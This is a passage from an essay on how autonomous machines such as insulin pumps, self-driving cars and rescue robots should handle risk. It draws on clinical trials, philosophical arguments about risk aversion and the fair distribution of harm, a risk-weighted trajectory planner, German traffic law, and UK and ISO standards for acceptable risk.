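Thoma confines her argument to machines that can assign a precise probability to each outcome. An insulin pump has to estimate these probabilities from late and incomplete information. Its sensor measures glucose in the fluid between cells, where Kovatchev says the level usually lags blood glucose by 4 to 10 minutes. Insulin injected under the skin takes about an hour to reach its peak effect, and the patient may eat or exercise in the meantime.

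*Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports how often a controller's forecast ranges contained the true glucose reading in simulated patients. The target was 90%. The ranges contained the reading 90.8% of the time under normal conditions, but only 87.2% of the time when patients ate meals without announcing them to the controller, even though the ranges were wider. An unannounced meal with 90 grams of carbohydrate raised the share of time that patients spent below 70 mg/dL from 3.8% to 6.9%.

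Those forecasts were only slightly off, but the worst outcomes are much harder to predict. In the 1990s trial, known variables could predict only about 8% of severe lows. A later model that used patients' history and their awareness of symptoms raised this to 18%. Kovatchev's own index, which summarises the scores of a patient's low readings, typically accounted for 40% to 55% of the variation in significant lows over the following three to six months.

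An imperfect probability estimate can be good enough to choose the right action. If a pump uses Kovatchev's scale, the full dose is right whether the chance of a low is 5% or 10%. A pump using the Magni scale has to distinguish a 1% chance from a 3% chance, which is hard to do. So the more weight a designer gives to a rare disaster, the more accurately the robot has to estimate small probabilities.

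### Time in range and severe lows

Trials have measured how well these devices manage the two harms. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents* (Steiman de Visser, Waraich and colleagues, 2025) combined 11 randomised trials covering 901 young people with type 1 diabetes. Compared with other insulin treatment, automated delivery increased the time patients spent between 70 and 180 mg/dL by 11.5 percentage points, or about two and three-quarter hours a day. The gain was largest at night. Time below 70 mg/dL also fell slightly.

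*Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* (Jendle, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports on 252 people who used either an automated pump or injections for six months. Among those who started with fairly good average glucose, pump users spent 2.8% of the time below 70 mg/dL, against 7.5% for those on injections, while average glucose stayed about the same. Among those who started with poor control, the pump both improved average glucose and reduced the lows. Several authors work for Medtronic, which makes the pump.

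A pump can reduce both harms because it makes glucose vary less. Kovatchev explains that if glucose swings widely, lowering the average pushes the bottom of each swing into the dangerous range. With smaller swings, the average can come down safely.

The results are similar for type 2 diabetes, in which the body responds poorly to insulin. In *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes* (2025), time in range rose from 48% to 64% over 13 weeks with automated delivery and from 51% to 52% without it. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten trials and found an average gain of 22 percentage points.

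The evidence on severe lows is much weaker. Steiman de Visser and colleagues could pool data on them from only four of the trials they combined. Severe lows were 1.7 times as common with automated delivery, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.63 to 4.60, so the devices might prevent about a third of severe lows or make them more than four times as common. Jendle and colleagues recorded none among pump users and two among people on injections, while the only one in the type 2 trial was in a patient using an automated device. *Efficacy and Safety of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Children and Adolescents* also finds such events too rare for firm conclusions.

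Diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body has too little insulin, is a clearer worry. Steiman de Visser and colleagues counted eight cases, seven of them in young people using automated systems. The groups using these systems were larger, but their estimated rate was still 2.2 times that of the comparison groups.

The expected harm of using a pump is hard to calculate because trials have measured the common, mild harms accurately, but the estimate for severe lows has a sevenfold range of uncertainty. For most patients, the extra hours in range probably outweigh a small rise in rare emergencies, if there is one, but the trials cannot yet show how large that rise could be.

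### Whether the spread of outcomes matters

Thoma mainly disputes the premise that the spread of outcomes is irrelevant. Someone who prefers a certain £100 to a 50% chance of £300 is risk averse about money, since the gamble is worth £150 on average. Expected utility theory allows this preference if the first £100 is worth more to the person than the next £200. It does not allow what Thoma calls "pure" risk aversion, disliking a wide spread even after counting every outcome at its full value to the person.

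An insulin pump can be risk averse about glucose but risk neutral about its risk score. Suppose one dose will certainly lead to a glucose reading of 180 mg/dL, and another gives equal chances of 112.5 and 250, which average about 181. On Kovatchev's risk scale, the first dose scores 7.7 and the second averages 11.2, so the pump chooses the first. The scale makes the pump avoid extreme readings by counting them heavily, but the pump still only minimizes the expected score. A pump that was also risk averse about the score would sometimes accept a worse expected score to make the very worst scores less likely.

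Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches in simulation. One version of their controller chose doses by the average cost of its forecasts. Another penalized uncertain forecasts and judged each plan by the average of its worst 20% of simulated results. With the second version, time below 70 fell from 6.1% to 3.8%, and for the worst-affected fifth of patients it fell from 18.4% to 11.0%. Time in range rose by 2.8 percentage points.

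This was a small test with ten virtual patients, and a separate safety program altered every dose that the final controller proposed. The test also doesn't show that spread is bad in itself, because the cautious controller did better on average too. More likely, it did better because the forecasts were imperfect and caution made up for some of their errors. That is a good practical reason to build in caution, even for someone who cares only about expected harm.

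The case for pure risk aversion has to rest on choices where the probabilities are right and caution has a real downside. An average can hide such a choice. *Continuous Glucose Monitors and Activity Trackers to Inform Insulin Dosing* notes that a high score on Kovatchev's index of low blood sugar may come from many mild episodes or a few serious ones. The expected-harm rule treats two patients with the same score alike, but a patient who is terrified of passing out may consider the few serious episodes worse.

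### One rescue or a hundred

Thoma gives two examples where she thinks risk aversion is reasonable. In the first, an automated rescue centre can send its only team to one of two accidents. At Accident 1, the team will certainly save one person. At Accident 2, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The expected number of lives saved is 1 at Accident 1 and 1.5 at Accident 2, so a risk-neutral machine sends the team to Accident 2. Thoma thinks that many people would choose Accident 1 and that this choice is neither irrational nor immoral. To strengthen the point, she lowers the chance of success at Accident 2 to 34%. The expected number saved there is then 1.02, so a risk-neutral machine still chooses Accident 2, where the team will probably save nobody, over saving one person for certain.

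In the second example, a self-driving car approaches someone stumbling at the side of the road. If it stays in its lane, there is a 0.3% chance that the person will fall in front of it and die. If it changes lanes, there is a 0.1% chance of a crash with a car coming up behind, which would kill the two people in that car. The expected number of deaths is 0.003 for staying and 0.002 for changing lanes, so a risk-neutral car would change lanes. Thoma thinks many people would stay in the lane to rule out killing two people.

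She then considers the same choices from the position of a designer, who must decide how the machine will behave every time. Over 100 independent rescues, always choosing Accident 1 saves exactly 100 people. Always choosing Accident 2 saves 150 on average, and Thoma puts the chance that it saves fewer than 100 at under 0.5% (the exact figure is about 0.04%). Over 100,000 independent lane-change decisions, staying kills about 300 people and changing lanes kills about 200. The chance that changing lanes would kill more is roughly 1 in 10,000. Thoma argues that choosing the "safe" option looks unreasonable at that scale.

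The number of repetitions needed depends on how close the options are. With a 34% chance of success at Accident 2, the risk-neutral policy has about a 46% chance of saving fewer people over 100 rescues. It would take about 27,000 rescues to bring that chance below 1%. A company with a million cars may face that many similar choices, but a regional rescue service won't. Thoma's argument is therefore strongest for common decisions with a clear difference in expected harm, and is little help with rare ones.

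### Whom the machine acts for

The two perspectives lead to different programs, so someone has to choose between them. Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem. A machine that is not morally responsible acts on behalf of some person or group, but it is often unclear which. It might act for its user, or for the kind of person who used to make the decision, such as a driver or a rescue coordinator. Or it might act for the designers and regulators who control thousands of such machines at once.

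If the car acts for its user, it should handle risk as a thoughtful user would, which may mean being risk averse. Reasonable people differ about how much risk to accept, and this approach respects those differences, for instance by letting users choose settings. If the designers do not know what a user would want, one option Thoma discusses is to adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Users are also closest to the consequences, since they decide to use the machine, may witness the accident and have to live with the memory. However, more people will almost certainly die overall under this approach, and Thoma adds that it seems unfair to blame designers for those deaths if they only did what users wanted.

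If the car acts for designers and regulators, it should be risk neutral, which will almost certainly save more lives. This view also fits the facts, since designers decide thousands of cases at once. But the cars will then sometimes make choices that a careful person in the same position would reject, and users may feel responsible for them. Companies or governments will also control decisions that individuals used to make.

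Thoma argues that the conflict remains even if the machine acts for everyone involved and they share responsibility. A program still has to choose one option, and which option is best depends on the perspective taken. The odds in each lane-change decision are the same whatever other cars do, so a risk-averse user gains nothing when other cars behave in a risk-neutral way. This differs from a traffic rule that benefits each driver once everyone follows it. In a shorter essay for the London School of Economics, Thoma says the right answer is not obvious and may vary by context.

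Both answers leave out the people whose lives are at stake. Suppose someone knows she will be one of the four victims in the rescue case but not which one. If the team goes to Accident 1, she has a 25% chance of being the person it saves. If the team goes to Accident 2, she has a 75% chance of being there and then a 50% chance of being rescued, or 37.5% overall. If she cares only about surviving, she should want the team to go to Accident 2, the risk-neutral choice, even if there is only ever one rescue. The same reasoning favors the lane change, which lowers her chance of dying from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,500.

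This weakens the case for following the user's preference about risk when the user is not in danger. In Thoma's lane-change example, the self-driving car's passenger is safe either way, so a cautious setting would put other people at greater risk to satisfy the passenger's aversion to two deaths. An insulin pump is different because both low and high glucose harm the user. If she would accept worse average glucose to be surer of never passing out, there is good reason to have the pump follow her preference.

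### When machines share their errors

Thoma's calculations assume that the repeated choices are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the probabilities for another. This is reasonable for a pedestrian's stumble but less so for a software fault, because machines that run the same program can all fail in the same way.

In the extreme case, a single factor, such as whether the centre's software has the right map, would decide the result at Accident 2 in all 100 rescues. Always choosing Accident 2 would then have a 50% chance of saving 300 people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. This is the original gamble with the number of people multiplied by 100, so repeating it doesn't reduce the risk. Even a correlation of only 0.1 between any two rescues raises the chance of saving fewer than 100 people from 0.04% to roughly 16%.

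The simulation by Zhang and colleagues suggests that a controller's errors cluster. In a larger test with 30 virtual patients, adolescents did worse than adults and children, spending 5.8% of the time below 70 compared with 4.4% for the whole group. Zhang and colleagues link this to adolescents' greater sensitivity to insulin. If real patients are similar, the same program would overdose the same kind of patient wherever a hospital prescribed it. Equipment faults can have a similar effect, because a fault in one sensor model would harm many of its users at once. When the simulation randomly dropped 5% of sensor readings, average time below 70 rose from 3.8% to 9.2%, and for the worst-affected fifth of patients from 11.0% to 37.4%.

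An insulin pump that adjusts its dose every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year, slightly more than the number in Thoma's lane-change calculation. But that doesn't give one user the same reason as a designer to be risk neutral. The insulin from one dose is still working when the pump delivers the next, and if the algorithm overestimates how much insulin she needs, it repeats that error all day. Severe low blood sugar could also kill her, and later good decisions would not make up for that.

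Shared errors can make risk aversion reasonable for designers too. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a software flaw makes every car underestimate the danger of changing lanes, so that the true chance of a fatal crash is 1% rather than 0.1%. Over 100,000 decisions, changing lanes would then kill about 2,000 people if the flaw exists and 200 if it does not, or 290 on average. Staying in lane would kill about 300. The expected-harm rule still favours changing lanes, but a regulator could reasonably refuse to accept a 1-in-20 chance of 2,000 deaths to save ten lives on average.

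## Dividing risk among people

A total of expected harm leaves out who will suffer it. Suppose a self-driving car with one passenger is overtaking a cyclist on a narrow road with a stone wall on the far side. Passing closer to the cyclist makes the car more likely to hit them, while moving further out makes it more likely to hit the wall. At the very edge of the road, hitting the wall could also throw the car back into the cyclist. The table gives each person's chance of dying, in deaths per hundred million overtakings.

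| Path | Cyclist | Passenger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very close | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Close | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Wide | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Very wide | 7 | 7 | 14 |

The very close and wide paths have the same total expected harm, so the expected-harm rule ranks them equally. But the cyclist bears all the risk on the very close path, while the passenger bears 40% of it on the wide path.

### Lowest total, worst off and smallest gap

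A car that minimises the total takes the close path, because every other path kills more people in the long run and each death counts the same whoever dies. Self-interest can also favour the close path, as it favoured the risk-neutral rescue that gave the four accident victims their best chance. Someone who is the cyclist as often as the passenger faces an average risk of 4.5 on the close path and 5 on the wide one, so she should want the close path. But someone who cycles everywhere and never rides in such a car faces a risk of 8 instead of 6, and never benefits from the passenger's lower risk.

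Giving priority to the worst off means choosing the path where the highest risk to any one person is lowest. That is the wide path, where the highest risk is 6. The idea comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people who did not know their own place in society would make its worst position as good as possible. Derek Leben has proposed a version for self-driving cars. The car estimates each person's chance of survival under each manoeuvre, then picks the manoeuvre where the lowest chance is highest. This rule is called maximin because it maximises the minimum.

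Maximin can greatly increase the risk to everyone else for a small gain to the worst-off person. Suppose a crash is unavoidable, and one manoeuvre gives a pedestrian a 10% chance of survival and each of five passengers a 90% chance. Another gives the pedestrian 11% and each passenger 12%. Maximin selects the second manoeuvre because it raises the lowest chance of survival from 10% to 11%, although the expected number of deaths rises from 1.4 to about 5.3.

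A milder rule gives the worst off extra weight but not absolute priority. One way to do this is to square each person's risk before adding. On the narrow road, the squares add up to 52 for the wide path and 65 for the close one, so the car still gives the cyclist more room. In the crash, they add up to 0.86 for the first manoeuvre and 4.66 for the second, so the car does not sacrifice five people for one percentage point of risk. The designer still has to decide how much extra weight to give the worst off.

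Equality is a poor guide by itself. On the very wide path, the two people face equal risk, but both are in more danger than on the wide path. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection, because a rule based only on equality can favour making someone worse off when nobody gains.

Designers of medical devices can sometimes reduce the risk to one group without increasing it for another. If an insulin program works less well for adolescents, as in the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, its manufacturer can tune it separately for them without making it worse for adults. A car passing a cyclist on a narrow road can't do that, because giving the cyclist more room brings the passenger closer to the wall.

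### Equal chances

When a harm cannot be split among people, a robot can still give each of them an equal chance of avoiding it. A coin toss would have done this for the two stand-ins heading for the hole.

When groups differ in size, giving everyone an equal chance of rescue means more people die. Suppose one patient is trapped in a side room and five in a ward, and an evacuation robot has time to reach only one of the two rooms. If the robot tosses a coin, all six patients have the same chance, but three die on average. If it always goes to the ward, one dies. As a compromise, the robot could pick one of the six patients at random and go to that patient's room. It would then reach the ward five times out of six, and about 1.7 patients would die on average.

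A defender of lotteries can argue that the patient in the side room has as much to lose as anyone in the ward, and that always saving the larger group gives her no chance. This is a reasonable complaint, but each of the five could make a similar one about a coin toss that halves their chance of survival. The case for a lottery is much stronger when the groups are the same size, because it then doesn't lower the expected number of survivors.

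### Harms too small to compete

The examples so far weigh deaths against deaths. Kauppinen's *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* describes a driver who must risk either permanently damaging a cyclist's arm or setting off a rock slide that would destroy a thousand people's parked cars but hurt nobody. The probability of harm is the same either way. If a ruined arm scores 500 for severity and a wrecked car scores 1, the cars total 1,000, and a robot that minimised the sum would risk the cyclist's arm. Kauppinen thinks the driver should risk the rock slide instead. Raising the score for an arm would not solve the problem, because some larger number of cars would still outweigh it.

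Kauppinen instead proposes minimising only the "morally relevant" expected harms, an idea inspired by the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve. A harm is relevant if a person's claim to be spared it is strong enough to compete with the other claims at stake. Losing a car does not compete with losing the use of an arm, so the loss of the thousand cars does not count. Three people's broken arms would still count for more than one person's.

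The principle needs care when harms come in several grades of severity. Suppose enough cases of paralysis can outweigh a death, and enough broken arms can outweigh paralysis, but no number of broken arms can outweigh a death. A robot might then prevent a hundred cases of paralysis instead of one death, and a hundred thousand broken arms instead of a hundred cases of paralysis, yet prevent one death instead of any number of broken arms. If it compared two options at a time, it would go round in a circle, as the hospital did with its tuberculosis drugs. It can avoid this by judging every claim against the strongest one in the whole situation. When it can prevent only one of the three harms, the broken arms don't count, because a death is at stake, and it prevents the hundred cases of paralysis. But if the death is no longer at stake, the broken arms count again, and the robot prevents them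 instead.

Kauppinen suggests that the car's program sort harms into perhaps five classes, from death down to damage to replaceable property. The car would first try to ensure that nobody dies, and would consider disabilities only once the chance of causing a death was negligible. This rule is stricter than the principle it is meant to carry out, since the car would prevent one death even if doing so caused any number of permanent disabilities. The rule also needs a cut-off for what counts as "negligible", because every journey carries some chance of killing someone, and without a cut-off the car would never consider lesser harms.

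### Risk beforehand or harm afterwards

Contractualism, in the version T. M. Scanlon developed, permits an action if a principle that nobody could reasonably reject allows it. People raise their objections individually, so even a million minor objections never add up to a major one. Contractualists disagree about whether a slight chance of damage to a person's arm gives that person a weak objection, because the chance is slight, or a strong one, because the injury would be serious.

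Suppose a city of a million people is considering delivery robots that would save every resident an hour a week and give each a one-in-a-million chance of dying in an accident that year. The policy is easy to justify when judged beforehand (*ex ante*), since each resident gets a useful service for a tiny risk. It looks much worse when judged by the harm that results (*ex post*), because there is a 63% chance that at least one resident will die if the risks are independent, and losing one's life is a far stronger objection to having the robots than losing an hour a week is to not having them.

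Scanlon originally held that a low probability of harm affects how much care people must take but does not weaken the complaint of the person who gets hurt. This view seems too strict if it forbids ordinary driving, which kills some people for the convenience of others. Allowing driving when people take enough precautions helps, but it is hard to decide how much precaution is enough without considering the probability of harm.

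Judging beforehand has the opposite problem. Suppose a health service can either save one known patient who will otherwise die, or remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death from each of a million people. The second option saves ten lives on average. Yet judging beforehand implies that the service should save the patient and let about ten strangers die, because none of the million has an objection nearly as strong as the patient's.

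For a robot, the answer also depends on when the risk is measured. When engineers write the software for a self-driving car, a cyclist may have a one-in-a-million chance of being in the car's path next year. When the car is skidding towards her, her chance of dying may be one in three. A rule of always hitting the smaller group might lower everyone's risk as measured at the design stage, but a person the car is about to hit because of that rule has a strong objection to it.

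Johann Frick, who defends judging beforehand, deals with this by requiring, roughly, that each stage of a policy be justifiable to everyone on the information available at that stage. Sending out carefully driven cars would pass this test, but steering at a visible pedestrian to protect several passengers probably would not. The test suits robots well because they constantly act on new information. But a policy that passes at every stage may kill more people overall than one that does not.

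### Who created the danger

In thought experiments, everyone is usually innocent. Kauppinen argues that in real accidents someone is often at fault, and that a robot should take this into account. In one of his cases, three students race each other home from a party, jump over a wall and land in front of a truck. The driver, Ricky, cannot stop, so she can either hit the three students or steer onto the footpath, where Sven is walking back to work. Minimising harm means hitting Sven. Kauppinen thinks this would be wrong, because the students' recklessness forced the choice and Sven should not suffer for it.

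In a second case, which differs only in why the runners are there, three marathon runners follow a misleading sign off the closed course and jump a barrier into the path of a car. They had every reason to think the road was clear, so they are as innocent as the pedestrian on the pavement, and the driver may steer towards the pedestrian to spare them.

On Kauppinen's account, people are responsible for a dangerous situation if they acted voluntarily, could have known that they were creating a significant risk of it, and had a reasonable alternative. They are then "liable" to the harm, meaning that it would not violate their rights, even if they do not deserve it. Other things being equal, a driver must shift the danger away from people who are not liable and onto those who are. Kauppinen supports this with contractualism, since someone who could easily have avoided the danger has a weaker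 objection to bearing it.

The argument implies that a car should sometimes put its passenger at greater risk than a bystander. In one example, Jerry's well-maintained car goes out of control through freak circumstances and can either hit Janey, who is sunbathing in a park, or crash into a ravine with Jerry inside. Jerry has done nothing blameworthy, but he chose to travel in a heavy machine that could endanger others, while Janey took no comparable risk. Kauppinen concludes that the car should direct more of the danger at Jerry. Because Jerry's responsibility is slight, the car might choose at random, with perhaps a 4/5 chance of risking his life and a 1/5 chance of risking hers.

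Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin object that a passenger whose car crashes acted no differently from other passengers and was merely unlucky. Kauppinen replies that bad luck removes blame but does not make it fair to shift the harm to a bystander. That seems right about Janey. The cyclist on the narrow road is a harder case, because she also chose to travel and knew that roads are dangerous, though her bicycle threatens other people far less than a car does. Kauppinen would excuse a driver taking a heart-attack victim to hospital, because the driver has no reasonable alternative, and the same reasoning should protect a patient in a self-driving ambulance.

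Another objection is that a moment's foolishness seems a poor reason to let three young people die instead of one. Kauppinen allows other considerations, such as preventing a catastrophe, to override liability, but does not say how many people would have to be at risk.

In practice, a car would have to tell the students from the marathon runners in a fraction of a second. Kauppinen, writing when self-driving cars still sometimes misread traffic lights, thought no machine would be able to do this in the near future. Cars that can't make this distinction would reduce the total number of deaths but increase the share that fell on the wrong people. Kauppinen thinks this may be acceptable if such cases are rare and the gain in safety is large.

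### A planner that divides risk by formula

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes an attempt to combine several of these principles in one program. The program generates many possible paths for a car, estimates the risk each path poses to everyone nearby, and picks the best. It repeats this at every time step.

A neural network predicts where each road user will go, giving a most likely path and a bell-shaped spread of uncertainty around it. The planner uses this prediction and the sizes of the two road users to calculate the probability that they will collide at each moment.

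To estimate injury, the planner starts with how abruptly a collision would change each party's speed. For road user A in a collision with B:

Δ*v*ₐ = *m*ᵦ / (*m*ₐ + *m*ᵦ) × √(*v*ₐ² + *v*ᵦ² − 2*v*ₐ*v*ᵦ cos α)

Here *m* is mass, *v* is speed before the collision and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. Suppose a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 50 km/h hits a cyclist from behind. The cyclist is travelling at 20 km/h and weighs 90 kilograms with the bicycle. The cyclist's speed changes by about 28 km/h and the car's by less than 2 km/h.

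A curve then converts the change in speed into a harm score between 0 and 1, adjusted for which part of the vehicle takes the impact. The score is based on the probability of an injury that doctors class as serious or worse. Geisslinger and colleagues used American crash records to fit separate curves for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as cyclists. They left out age and sex, and deliberately did not rank death above a lifelong disability.

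The planner multiplies collision probability by harm to get a person's risk at each moment. It takes the highest of these as the person's risk for the whole path, because the chances of hitting the same person at successive moments are not independent. If the risk is 0.004 at one moment and 0.006 at the next, the risk for the whole path is 0.006.

The planner then applies five principles. One is a maximum acceptable risk, which excludes any path above a set limit unless no better kind of path is available. The others form a cost, and the planner prefers paths where this is low:

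*J* = *w*₁ × average risk + *w*₂ × average gap + *w*₃ × (greatest possible harm)^γ − *w*₁ × responsibility deduction

Minimising the average risk gives the lowest total risk, and minimising the average gap in risk between pairs of people promotes equality. The third term is a form of maximin, but unlike Leben's rule it ignores probability. On its own, it would rank a 50% chance of a harm scoring 0.8 as better than a one-in-a-million chance of a harm scoring 0.9. The exponent γ, which is at least 1, shrinks this term to compensate. The planner adds penalties for discomfort and delay to acceptable paths, but if no path is acceptable, it compares them by risk alone.

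*Autonomous driving* (2023), the Technical University of Munich's announcement of the work, describes a car waiting to overtake a cyclist while a truck approaches. If the situation is unclear, the car stays behind the cyclist until the risk to everyone is acceptable.

The result depends heavily on the weights. If average risk and the gap are weighted equally, the wide path (5 + 2) and the very wide path (7 + 0) on the narrow road both total 7, although the wide path is safer for both people. If the passenger's risk on the wide path rose from 4 to 6 and the cyclist's stayed the same, the total would fall to 6. Other terms aside, the planner would favor putting the passenger at greater risk even though nobody would benefit. To prevent this, the weight on the gap must be no more than half the weight on average risk, however many people are involved.

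The responsibility deduction reduces how much a person's risk counts by a fraction *r*, which is always below 1. A road user who breaks a traffic rule or had more room to avoid the collision gets a higher *r*. Motor vehicles get a small *r* whatever they do, because of the danger they bring to the road. Adding up risks would give Kauppinen's verdict about the three students and Sven only if the students' *r* were above 2/3, since at 1/2 the three students would still count for one and a half people.

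Geisslinger and colleagues intend that endangering a responsible person should never improve an action's score, but their printed formula does not guarantee this. It divides the total risk, but not the deduction, by the number of road users. With four road users, any *r* above 1/4 makes the score improve as that person's risk rises. Dividing the deduction by the same number would correct this. They also acknowledge that the program could not distinguish a careless pedestrian from one running for their life.

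The team tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and some designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. They weighted the principles equally but left out responsibility because the simulated road users could not react to the car.

Most risks were near zero, so the researchers looked at the 100 highest for each group. The ethical planner put the car at about the same risk as the selfish one did, but lowered the risk to others, most of all to cyclists and pedestrians. Cyclists and pedestrians still faced higher risks than other road users because they get hurt more badly in a collision. The paper treats them as one group and shows the differences in charts without exact figures. The accident results were less clear, with similar total harm to people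 outside the car under both planners. The researchers attribute this partly to the small number of accidents.

This is fair evidence that a car can protect cyclists without much loss to its passengers, at least in simulation. It does not show that these weights are the right ones, and the team says society should choose them. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) later used the same kind of risk measure to train a planner by trial and error on recorded traffic. It reports that the planner reduced risk compared with other methods and still drove well.

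### How the risk looks to other road users

The Munich planner calculates everyone's risk from the car's own information. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) argue in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* that this leaves out what other road users know. When a self-driving car overtakes through a slower driver's blind spot and cuts in, the car may have measured the gap precisely, but the other driver does not know what it is about to do. The paper also says that the planner ignores differences in how badly a crash would hurt each side. That seems mistaken, because the planner's injury formula gives the cyclist and the car very different scores.

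Their own planner considers only collisions that involve the car. For each road user the car might collide with, it estimates two risks, one based on the car's uncertainty about that road user and the other on that road user's likely uncertainty about the car. An "egoistic" setting minimises the car's own risk, an "altruistic" one minimises the risk to others as they would see it, and a "collective" one minimises the average of the two.

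The simulations covered 683 scenarios at junctions, merging points and a highway, each repeated with different settings. Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective one raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to every other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic setting did worst overall. It put the car in considerable danger without consistently making others much safer than the collective setting did.

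The collective setting did not always make the car drive more cautiously. In one merging scenario, the car accelerated into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict its movements well, but when they could not, it braked and merged behind the next vehicle, where there was more room.

Tolksdorf and colleagues set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, at low, moderate and high levels, because models of what people expect from a car are still at an early stage. The percentages measure estimated risk, not crashes. A driver's uncertainty can be dangerous because a surprised driver may brake or swerve, but the simulated vehicles kept to their paths whatever the car did. The test therefore shows how the car's behaviour changes, but not how many injuries that would prevent. Driving predictably is still worthwhile, because being frightened by a car is unpleasant even when the car is in full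 control.

### The German rule on unavoidable harm

Germany has put some rules for these cases into law. In 2017 an Ethics Commission appointed by the transport ministry decided that self-driving cars must be programmed to accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. In an unavoidable accident, the programming may not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. The commission also prohibited offsetting one victim against another, but accepted that programming which reduces the number of injuries in general may be justifiable. This resembles Frick's position, which can allow a policy that lowers everyone's risk and still forbid choosing a victim on the road. The commission's rule that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who are not involved supports Kauppinen's view of Jerry and Janey.

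Parliament turned some of this into law in 2021, in section 1e of the Road Traffic Act. As passed, the section requires driverless cars to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the car must harm one legally protected interest or another, the system must consider how important each is, with human life first. If every option endangers human life, the system may not weigh people by personal characteristics. bidt, a Bavarian institute that studies digital change, likewise describes German rules as protecting vulnerable road users and prohibiting decisions based on personal characteristics.

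Sections 1d to 1l of the Act still governed driverless cars in May 2026, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026) by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the German parliament's research service. These sections allow such cars only in approved areas, and few are in use.

The clause would put the cyclist's arm ahead of the thousand parked cars, because it ranks interests by importance. It does not settle which path the overtaking car should take, since every path endangers a life and none depends on anyone's personal characteristics. The clause is also hard to reconcile with the Munich planner's harm score, which does not rank death above other serious injuries.

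The same impact is more likely to kill an eighty-year-old than a twenty-year-old, so a car that ignores age will underestimate the older person's danger. A rule that favoured the worst off would use age to protect older people. The ban on using age prevents this, but it also prevents cars from counting older people's lives for less. The ban is probably sensible for a car, which can only guess a stranger's age, but not for a medical robot, which needs a patient's age to choose a safe dose.

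The Act also requires the keeper of a driverless car to store data about accidents, near misses and unplanned swerves. According to the current text reprinted by Verkehrslexikon, this data includes the car's position, speed and acceleration, but not the risk the car estimated for each person. An investigator could therefore tell that a car had swerved towards a cyclist, but not how it had weighed her safety against the passenger's.

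## Risk thresholds: how much is acceptable and when to act

The Munich planner's maximum acceptable risk is a risk ceiling, the highest risk a robot may impose on a person or a population. Robots also need an action threshold, the probability of danger above which intervening is better than waiting. For example, a risk ceiling can keep a car from passing a cyclist too closely, while an action threshold determines how likely it must be that a shape in the road is a person before the car brakes hard.

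People call both the ceiling and the action threshold "risk thresholds", which is confusing because lowering them has different effects. Lowering the ceiling makes a robot do fewer risky things to people, while lowering the action threshold makes it intervene more often, and each intervention carries some risk.

### Three bands of risk

Loro (2016) points out in *Macabre Ethical Dilemmas* that a self-driving car can avoid all chance of harm only by staying parked. A useful limit on risk therefore has to be above zero, and someone has to choose the number. In 2001, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, published its own figures in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which sorts activities into three bands by each person's annual chance of dying from them.

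| Yearly risk of death | Band | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Unacceptable | Reduce the risk or stop, unless there are exceptional reasons to continue |
| Between those limits and 1 in a million | Tolerable | Reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable | Usually nothing more, unless a practicable improvement is available |

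The limit for the public covers people who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society". It is ten times stricter than the limit for workers, who earn a wage from the activity and can leave the job.

HSE admits that the upper limits rarely matter in practice. Even in construction, only about 1 in 21,000 workers died on the job in 1999–2000. Most activities fall in the middle band, where the duty to keep reducing risk applies. HSE traces this duty to a Court of Appeal case about whether a mine had to secure the roof and sides of an underground road. The court weighed the risk against the measures needed to remove it.

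Suppose a hospital's delivery robots expose each of 200 staff to a 1-in-100,000 risk of death every year. Over ten years, the expected number of deaths is 0.02. A better sensor that halved the risk would prevent 0.01 deaths. HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million in 2001, so the sensor's safety benefit is worth about £10,000. HSE weights the comparison towards safety, so the hospital should buy the sensor even at £15,000, and may refuse only if the cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

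The upper limits rest on the moral idea that everyone has a right to some level of protection, whatever others would gain by removing it. Decisions in the middle band depend on weighing costs and benefits. HSE combines the two approaches because each has a known fault. Cost-benefit analysis alone would allow any risk to one person if enough others gained, while regulators who enforce fixed limits tend to rely on worst-case scenarios that overstate the danger. HSE also warns against treating its figures as rigid benchmarks. Industry still uses them widely, in ways that Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues object to in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*.

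### Weighing a medical device's benefits against its risks

HSE's limits would make no sense for patients. Heart surgery that kills 2% of patients is 200 times the limit for the public, but someone with a 50% chance of dying without it would usually be wise to have it.

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, sets no acceptable level of risk. The manufacturer chooses its own criteria in advance, then estimates the probability and severity of each harm its device could cause. It must reduce risks through safer design where it can, then through protective features such as alarms, and only then through warnings and training. If a risk still exceeds the manufacturer's criterion and no practicable measure would lower it, the manufacturer may go ahead only if evidence shows that the medical benefits outweigh the risk. It must also judge whether the benefits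 outweigh all the remaining risks together.

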